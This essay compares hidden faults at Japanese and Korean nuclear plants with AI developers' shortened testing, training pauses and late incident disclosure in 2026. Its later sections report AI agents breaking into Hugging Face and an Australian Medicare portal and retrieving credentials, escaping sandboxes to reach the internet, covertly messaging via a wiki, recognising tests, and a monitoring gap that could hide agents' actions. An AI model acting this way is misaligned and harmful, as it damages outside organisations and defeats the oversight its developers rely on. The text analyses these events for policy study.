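In August 2002 Japan's nuclear safety agency said it had evidence that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified records of cracks at its three nuclear plants in the late 1980s and early 1990s. TEPCO had listed 29 suspect records from 13 reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). Most of these records were about the shroud, a stainless steel cylinder around the reactor core.

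TEPCO eventually classed 16 of the cases as improper. Staff found cracks in the shroud of one Fukushima Daiichi reactor in 1993, 1995 and 1996. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* records that the inspection reports mentioned signs of cracks in their English versions but not in their Japanese ones. The company also kept the cracks from the ministry that regulated it. In 1989, staff found cracks in a steam dryer and told the ministry about the serious ones.

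TEPCO had chosen to do these inspections itself, so the ministry was presumably not waiting for the results. Grossman and Milgrom's argument fails when the regulator is not waiting for results.

Maintenance staff, their managers and inspectors from the contractor, General Electric International, could have known about the cracks. A former employee of the contractor told the ministry about them in July 2000, according to a campaign statement on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. For the next two years, only the regulators and TEPCO's executives knew, the trade publication NS Energy reported. Some cracks stayed secret for over a decade, and the regulator was responsible for part of the delay. TEPCO's president resigned.

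In its own report on the affair, TEPCO said that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections and restarting their plants on schedule, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The company added that staff would have had to follow earlier practice even if they thought it was wrong. It also maintained that none of the cases had involved a safety problem.

That claim was self-serving but not absurd. Japan then had no standard for how much cracking a reactor in service could tolerate, so staff could expect any crack they reported to lead to a repair or a long argument. The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003) reported that the safety agency later decided a cracked shroud at another company's reactor, Onagawa 1, would pose no hazard for five years even if the cracks grew.

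TEPCO's conduct at Fukushima Daiichi 1 is harder to defend. In 1991 and 1992 it manipulated tests of the reactor's airtightness, which people nearby would depend on in an accident. Regulators planned to suspend the reactor for a year, according to *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*, a reposted press article. That is twice the 180 days needed to deter concealment if the chance of being caught is one in ten. But the authorities found out about ten years late, and at 8% interest the suspension would have had to last about 410 days. The full cost to TEPCO was much larger, because by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

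### The chain reaction at Shika

On 18 June 1999, workers at Hokuriku Electric's Shika 1 reactor were preparing to test its shutdown system during a planned outage. Three control rods slipped out of position, probably because someone had adjusted a valve wrongly. This started a self-sustaining chain reaction in the core (criticality) that lasted 15 minutes. The lids of both the reactor vessel and the containment were off, according to CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. The company said the event caused no damage.

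The plant's manager decided not to tell the government, and staff kept no records of the event, which remained secret for almost eight years. In late 2006 TEPCO discovered more falsified data, on cooling water at Fukushima, and regulators told utilities to search their archives and report anything they had hidden. Hokuriku admitted the Shika event on 15 March 2007. Regulators ordered Hokuriku to stop the reactor for checks the same day, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 ordered to shut down* (2007). They later rated the event at INES level 2.

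Japan Press Weekly, which has links to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that Hokuriku had kept quiet because it feared delaying the second reactor it was about to build at Shika. Construction had begun by August 1999, within weeks of the incident. Reporting the incident could also have extended the outage, which ended on 23 July. If that account is right, the largest cost of reporting may have been a later start for the second reactor.

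Hokuriku's second reactor was already out of service with broken turbine blades when the event became public. The company had planned to restart it in May 2007 but had to keep the whole plant shut, according to World Nuclear News' *High court overturns Shika 2 shutdown order*.

Other companies had hidden similar slips. After one at a TEPCO reactor in 1993, the company changed its operating procedure but told no other plants. Utilities could have prevented the event at Shika by sharing such information, according to Japan Press Weekly (2007). Most of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies' plants, so an owner has no commercial reason to consider it when deciding whether to report.

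### The blackout at Kori

The South Korean reactor Kori 1, near Busan, was shut for refuelling on 9 February 2012 when a worker's mistake during a test cut off its outside power. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start. For 12 minutes the plant had no power for the pumps that cool the fuel, which gives off heat long after the chain reaction stops. The water in the reactor warmed by about 20 degrees Celsius before staff restored power.

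South Korea's nuclear regulator found that the plant manager and senior staff had agreed not to report the blackout at Kori 1 and left it out of the plant's records. They kept it hidden for about a month. A Busan city councillor overheard people discussing it in a restaurant and began asking questions, and the company informed the regulator on 12 March. The regulator ordered the reactor to shut down and rated the event at level 2. The reactor did not run again until August.

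The manager reportedly feared losing the public's trust, less than a year after Fukushima. The outage was due to end in early March, so reporting the blackout might have delayed the restart. However, the account that emerged from the inquiry emphasized public reaction more than lost output.

### Selected earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric hid something different at its Hamaoka plant, which is on a part of the Japanese coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The plant's three remaining reactors have been idle since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to stop them after the Fukushima accident. In 2014 and 2015 the company applied to restart two of them. Each can produce about 1,100 MW, so at the illustrative margin a year's delay would have cost around $640m. Unlike TEPCO's staff, who had tried to keep an outage from growing longer, Chubu's were trying to end one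 that had lasted for years.

Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking that the plant might have to withstand. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's regulator since 2012, that it had simulated 20 seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to their average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had actually asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases nearly 30,000. A thousand waves can be split into 50 groups of 20, each with its own wave closest to the average, so an engineer could present any of 50 waves as the result of the approved method.

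In other cases staff chose the wave first, then found 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). An outside committee of lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper conduct in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion.

The manipulation began by 2012 at the latest. Whistleblowers at Chubu complained in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA broadly accepted the company's estimate in 2023 and learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, from an outside tip. When it started questioning Chubu that May, the company rewrote the data for 69 of the assessments. Chubu disclosed the manipulation publicly in January 2026, and the NRA suspended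 its review two days later.

It is still unclear how far Chubu Electric understated the danger. In *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of its March report to the government, the company said it could not confirm what effect the manipulation had on the waves it selected.

From 2017, senior managers, including then-president Satoru Katsuno, reprimanded staff because the review was behind schedule. The committee concluded that this contributed to a policy of not disclosing anything the NRA might question, according to Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に*. The committee did not find that managers had ordered falsification. The engineering department had itself drawn up an unrealistic timetable and had not told senior managers how severe the NRA's criticism was, according to 聯合新聞網's *濱岡核電廠竄改數據*, a Taiwanese summary of Japanese press coverage. Some staff believed the plant was safe and that they were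 doing the right thing.

The reprimands came five years after the manipulation began, so they may have kept it going but can't have started it. By 2012, however, the reactors had been idle for months, and Chubu had good reason to want to restart them.

The committee also blamed features of the system that made misconduct hard to detect, according to software engineer 若杉's blog post *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (2026). Few outsiders could have noticed that Chubu had generated thousands of waves instead of 20.

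Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, after more than a decade of review, and its president and chairman resigned. In November the company asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay and said a former head of nuclear civil engineering would return half of two years' salary, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). These sums are far smaller than the value of an early restart, but the managers would not personally have received most of that value.

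### Lost output and other motives

At Shika, Kori and Hamaoka, the reactor was already stopped when people began hiding information, and TEPCO's staff concealed what they had found in inspections. In these cases people were trying to meet a date, usually for a restart, and nobody ignored an alarm to keep a reactor running. This fits the economic explanation, because staff find most faults during planned outages, when each extra day is easiest to count.

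But the people who hid the faults would not have lost the money themselves. TEPCO and Hokuriku were regional monopolies in the 1990s, and regulated prices let them recover much of their costs from customers. Kori's owner belonged to a state-controlled group. If lost profit fully explained concealment, we would expect to find it mainly at companies whose shareholders bore the cost of downtime. Four known cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that concealment happens without strong pressure from shareholders.

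Fear of blame partly explains why employees try to avoid downtime even though the company bears the cost. An engineer doesn't lose $0.8m when a reactor stands idle for a day, but may have to explain the delay to an angry company president. Fear of blame and the cost of downtime were therefore probably parts of the same cause at Hamaoka. They are easier to separate at Kori, because the blackout would have embarrassed the manager even if the restart had gone ahead on time.

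The belief that a rule is unrealistic explains the hidden cracks at TEPCO better than it explains the concealment at Shika or Kori, because no competent engineer could have dismissed an accidental chain reaction or a total loss of power as a technicality. Even at TEPCO, the belief is not a full explanation without schedule pressure, because staff will usually follow a rule they think is pointless if it doesn't delay their work.

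Loyalty is most useful for explaining why the secrets lasted. An engineer who inherits a false record must either repeat it or expose the colleagues who wrote it. Reporting also has worse consequences after the first lie, because the plant faces a penalty for lying on top of the 20 days of output it would have lost anyway. When Chubu's staff rewrote data in 2025, they were probably protecting themselves from exposure as much as the restart. Offering leniency only for prompt reports doesn't help people in this position.

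These cases became known through a former contractor, an order to search old records, a conversation in a restaurant and an outside tip. Routine inspections found none of them, so there may be others that nobody has disclosed, including in the United States, where FirstEnergy also misled its regulator about Davis-Besse.

### Why reports are not a count of failures

The number of reports depends on how many faults there are, what share of them staff notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose a plant's faults fall from 100 to 80 a year while the share that staff notice and report rises from 50% to 75%. Reports then rise from 50 to 60, although the plant is in better condition.

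Japan's safety agency admitted in 2003 that it had seen streaks on reactor parts during inspections in 2001 but had not recognised them as cracks. A fault may therefore go unreported because someone saw it and honestly failed to identify it.

Changes in reporting rules also affect the number of reported events. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the requirements to reduce or eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance. A fall in reports after that year could reflect the new rule, improvements at the plants or both.

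Campaigns for honesty, by contrast, make the year of disclosure look worse than it was. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to falsifying technical data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A chart by date of disclosure would place all of these cases in 2007. TEPCO was likely to escape punishment for them because a three-year time limit had passed, so it risked less by confessing.

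Researchers can sometimes estimate how many problems go unreported by comparing two independent searches. Suppose an owner reports 60 problems, and inspectors working separately find 20, of which the owner had reported 15. The owner seems to report three-quarters of its problems, so the true number is probably about 80. The estimate is too low if the problems the owner hides are also the ones inspectors are least likely to find. At Hamaoka, the NRA examined the company's seismic estimate for years and accepted it, so this method would have counted no hidden problems there.

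## Shortened tests and halted training at AI developers

An AI developer in the United States mostly decides for itself how long to test a model and when to release it, whereas FirstEnergy needed the NRC's consent to postpone its inspection at Davis-Besse.

### How a launch date shortens testing

Evaluations come late because the version that customers will use does not exist until training is almost over. Testers can start on a saved copy, but the last weeks of training may add abilities the copy lacked. If the launch date is fixed, any delay in training shortens the time for tests. Suppose a developer plans to finish training on 1 May and launch on 1 June. If training overruns by two weeks, 17 days remain, and a tester who needs ten days to set up realistic tasks has one week to run them.

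Outside testers have even less control, because they need the developer to give them accounts, high usage limits and often a version of the model without the usual refusals. They need that version because a model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. The developer also decides when they start. If outside testers need more time, they can only publish their doubts or decline to give an opinion, whereas an NRC inspector can recommend keeping a reactor shut.

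Competitors' plans can influence the launch date. OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

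A short test can miss dangerous abilities that a longer one would probably find. For example, if testers had a 2% chance each day of finding a particular dangerous ability, they would have a 13% chance of finding it within a week, 43% within four weeks, and 97% within six months. Automation can make up for lost time, but testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to find as much in a week as in six months.

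### How long testers have had

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut testing time from months to days. They blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was due out within days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

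That reply is plausible for standard tests, which a developer can run on many machines at once, but less convincing for the open-ended exploration that took GPT-4's testers two months. The eight anonymous sources may also have had grievances, but eight is a lot for a story like this, and they described the motive as well as the decision.

Some testers had more time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 for about three weeks, which it still called a relatively short time. It had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer and could also read the model's reasoning. The Financial Times and METR accounts are compatible, because OpenAI can give testers access on different dates.

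Testing periods for 2026 models look similar. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with a release), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version in late January, less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo noticed that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's behaviour, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic also acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug its own evaluation systems, which a badly behaved model could have exploited.

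OpenAI's most capable model of the summer, GPT-6 Astra, had a longer final stage. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would expand safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, so testers inside the company had at least 27 days after the first worrying results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, mentions outside red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards) but does not give the number of days outside testers had. A new round of internal red-teaming was still under way.

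The time available for testing before launch matters less if outside testers already have access to the company. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices independently, and Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers can study a model before it has a launch date and continue after it goes on sale, but Anthropic could withdraw their access.

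### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025 several developers released models before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, in February and published its system card about three weeks later. Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental. Elon Musk's company xAI published a report on Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier.

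A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, since staff may have finished testing and been slow to write up the results. But it means customers start using a model before outsiders can criticise the tests. OpenAI did publish its safety report on Astra with the release, and amended it on 29 September to cover new always-on agents that use the model (OpenAI, 2026).

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

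Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety requirements. The new version allows the company to relax those requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm once such a model is available.

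That reason is stronger for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second unguarded model may help them very little. But suppose each developer's model has an independent 5% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. A second such model then nearly doubles the overall risk, from 5% to 9.75%. OpenAI's reason is therefore a better argument for weakening safeguards against misuse than for weakening safeguards against a model that acts on its own. The condition about overall risk should prevent the company from weakening safeguards of the second kind, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

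In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if it could not make the next level of capability safe. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor had already created the same risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

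Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone. The argument may be correct, and many people at Anthropic evidently believe it, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling new models.

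Under the new rule, whether Anthropic has to pause depends largely on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Its chief executive later described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead and will seldom have to pause. The rule change is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of falling behind can weaken a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. It does not show that Anthropic then went without a particular safeguard.

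In mid-August 2026, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own work.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI first stopped work in July, when it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

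OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolated environments where models train and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. Even then, the company held back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it paused training. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its announcement gives two causes, the attack and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) had reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced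 the company to pause training. He said this more than a week before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, and a later OpenAI statement also describes the pause as following the attack.

The attack therefore probably caused the two-week pause, although staff may already have had private doubts about Astra. Astra played a larger part in the longer hold on the largest run. Forlini notes that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level until it had better safeguards. The framework seems to have delayed OpenAI's work in this case.

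OpenAI said the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4m and $15m. Idle chips could have cost much more. The company trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks would waste about $100m. The real loss was probably lower, because smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

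Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, the company had already delayed the release of an open-weight model in 2025 because Altman wanted more time for safety checks. OpenAI could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded the files.

### Monitoring and pausing compared

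OpenAI estimates that its new automated monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, including the attempts scored during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer spends $50m a day on computing, including $15m on inference that needs monitoring, and the monitoring costs $3m a day, or about $1.1bn a year. If the developer can obtain the extra chips, monitoring doesn't delay any model. A two-week pause that delays a release by two weeks would cost $252m at the earlier illustrative figure of $18m a day. A year of monitoring would cost over four times as much as the pause, but a developer racing to launch may still prefer monitoring.

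The developer can also recover some of the money through higher prices, but it cannot recover two weeks of its lead over competitors that way. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI may have to raise its prices in the long term to pay for monitoring.

Monitoring delays work when it raises an alarm. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A developer in a hurry could be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, much as a reactor owner might want to widen the limits that trigger an automatic shutdown. Nuclear regulators supervise those limits closely, whereas OpenAI sets its own limits.

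### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, even though it had argued against a general pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, after someone mistakenly left the models with internet access.

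Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. Training could continue in less risky environments, so Anthropic could limit the delay by rearranging its work. Stopping work can also reduce testing, as the halt to outside cyber evaluations shows. The evaluations had become a source of danger, but while they are suspended the developer learns less about what its models can do.

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

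In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and, according to the Press Trust of India, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

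This pause was shorter than the summer one, but it also covered OpenAI's own use of the models in research. Customers could still use the models already on sale. OpenAI spent some of the time having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and blocked internet access before resuming, but did not publish what the pause had cost.

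OpenAI announced that it had resumed training only on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

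At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI added its new always-on agents to that model's safety report the day after the news.

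OpenAI gave no estimate of the lost sales. It had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses do not want an agent with access to their files to exceed its instructions. Even so, it put its staff's concerns ahead of the planned launch date of a nearly finished product, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that launch dates always prevail.

### Anthropic's delay from November

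On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training (pretraining) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's files against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

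Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build better-protected computing systems, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had kept updating its top models in the preceding months, so customers had still received improvements. Amodei referred to "costly delays" but gave no figure. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which suggests that its security had needed work.

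*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic describes the shorter wait as an experiment that it may extend.

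One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a serious deception. The original training schedule would settle the question, but it is not public.

Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that security work had delayed training by more than a month, probably the same delay the essay describes. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so this is stronger evidence than the essay alone. It still does not establish how much computing capacity was idle.

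Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may have had other causes, and investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus. Still, it is some evidence that investors would not immediately punish a developer for announcing a delay of this length.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration in Anthropic's work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But even with the delay, Anthropic could still advance further over a year than it did before.

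### Restraint or reaction

Only some of these stops came before outsiders knew of the problem, so they differ as evidence of restraint.

| What stopped | Length | Did outsiders already know of the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Partly: the attack was public, but the Astra results came from OpenAI's own tests |
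| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably: Anthropic had disclosed its incidents a month before it announced the pause |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September | 11 days | Probably not |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | No known public incident |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No incident, by Anthropic's account |

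The summer pauses look mostly like reactions. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI would have faced severe criticism if it had carried on as before. The September pause is better evidence of restraint because it appears to have started on 20 September (11 days before 1 October), several days before the company told the public. However, the Associated Press linked that pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. If that is right, embarrassment may have contributed to this decision too.

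Even the later stops came after a summer of incidents, while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Another attack could have driven away customers or led to stricter rules. A developer that fears those outcomes has a selfish reason to stop, which is consistent with the rival prediction. Without the public incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic might have fixed the same problems more slowly or without halting work.

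Employees' opinions also matter to these companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors take notice of a practice once candidates cite it as their reason for turning those companies down. Amodei has an interest in presenting caution as good for business, but if he is right, a developer can recover some of the cost of a pause by keeping researchers whom competitors would hire.

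Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The pauses so far are consistent with that view, since both companies accepted delays of weeks without giving up their competitive positions.

The timing of the restarts is less reassuring than the decisions to stop. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after what it described as substantial security work, and another model got past its restrictions 23 days later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI restarted early to meet a deadline, and the security work may have been harder than its engineers expected. But OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough, whereas Millstone's owner had to let outsiders check its corrections.

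## When AI developers disclose incidents

In 2026 AI developers were almost as free to choose when to tell others about an incident as when to restart their training runs. In most of the known incidents that year, a model that was being trained or tested went beyond its task and got into another organisation's computers, or tried to.

A developer may disclose an incident late because it doesn't know what its model did, as when nobody was watching the run or has read its logs. It may also know and keep quiet, and only this kind of delay is selective disclosure. To tell the two apart, we need to know when the developer found out, as well as when the incident happened, when those affected or a government first heard of it, and when it became public.

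| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Those affected or a government heard | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | Spring to about June | Before September | European Commission: by 7 September | By 5 September, through Reuters |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | Probably July | — | 30 July, through Anthropic |
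| Google's Gemini guessed login details for several systems | May | — | — | September, through the press, then Google |
| OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, through the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face noticed first | 16 July, through Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents tried to get round controls on US government sites | Summer | — | By 25 September | 25 September, through OpenAI |
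| OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | By 20 September | Within 15 minutes | — | Between 20 and 25 September, through OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly, but never ran them | Autumn | — | — | 18 November, through OpenAI |

*All dates are in 2026, and those for Medicare are in Australian time. A dash marks a date that is not firmly established.*

Better monitoring can shorten the first kind of delay. Within 15 minutes, OpenAI's system flagged the agent that reached a chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*. The Medicare breach in June went unnoticed for almost eight weeks. OpenAI expanded its monitoring between the two incidents. No public evidence shows that the company wanted to remain ignorant, but a developer that spends little on monitoring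 will find fewer incidents to disclose.

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, counted 59 public incidents up to 30 October. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. That figure includes the time before companies discovered the incidents, so it doesn't measure how long they kept quiet. Companies fully explained the root cause in only 24% of cases, and named the exact model and version in only 12%.

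### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the fullest timeline. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, meant only for internal use, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria, Australia. After struggling to get the figures, the model found a way into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

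Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

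| Who knew | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, apparently | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI and, once it read the email, the Australian government | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

Late discovery therefore accounts for over half of the 97 days, but OpenAI has to explain the 29 days in the middle.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to establish more facts before disclosing what had happened, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He apologised and said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports.

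Waiting to check the facts is reasonable, but the email that followed contained few of them. It covered one agency and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged activity at four Australian agencies and said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from Services Australia. The public documents do not show whether staff spent most of the 29 days on other parts of an enormous review and learned the rest only later, or knew more than they wrote.

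OpenAI also chose a slow way to report the breach. It emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws and that Services Australia checks once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government therefore caused some of the delay in the last 14 days. Its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

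Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a much better opportunity to disclose the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, 20 days after his security team had documented it, but the subject did not come up. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* says OpenAI treated the breach as a technical issue, but lawyers were evidently consulted before the notice went out. Consulting lawyers is ordinary practice after a breach and doesn't show that they delayed anything. There is also no public evidence that Altman knew of the breach when he met the minister.

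OpenAI has since been faster. In the week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another case within 48 hours. This was probably the case that TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes, in which a model researching wildfires inferred hidden details of a state database. A month's wait was therefore avoidable, although a company can act faster on an incident it catches as it happens than on one it finds in old logs.

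### The attack on Hugging Face

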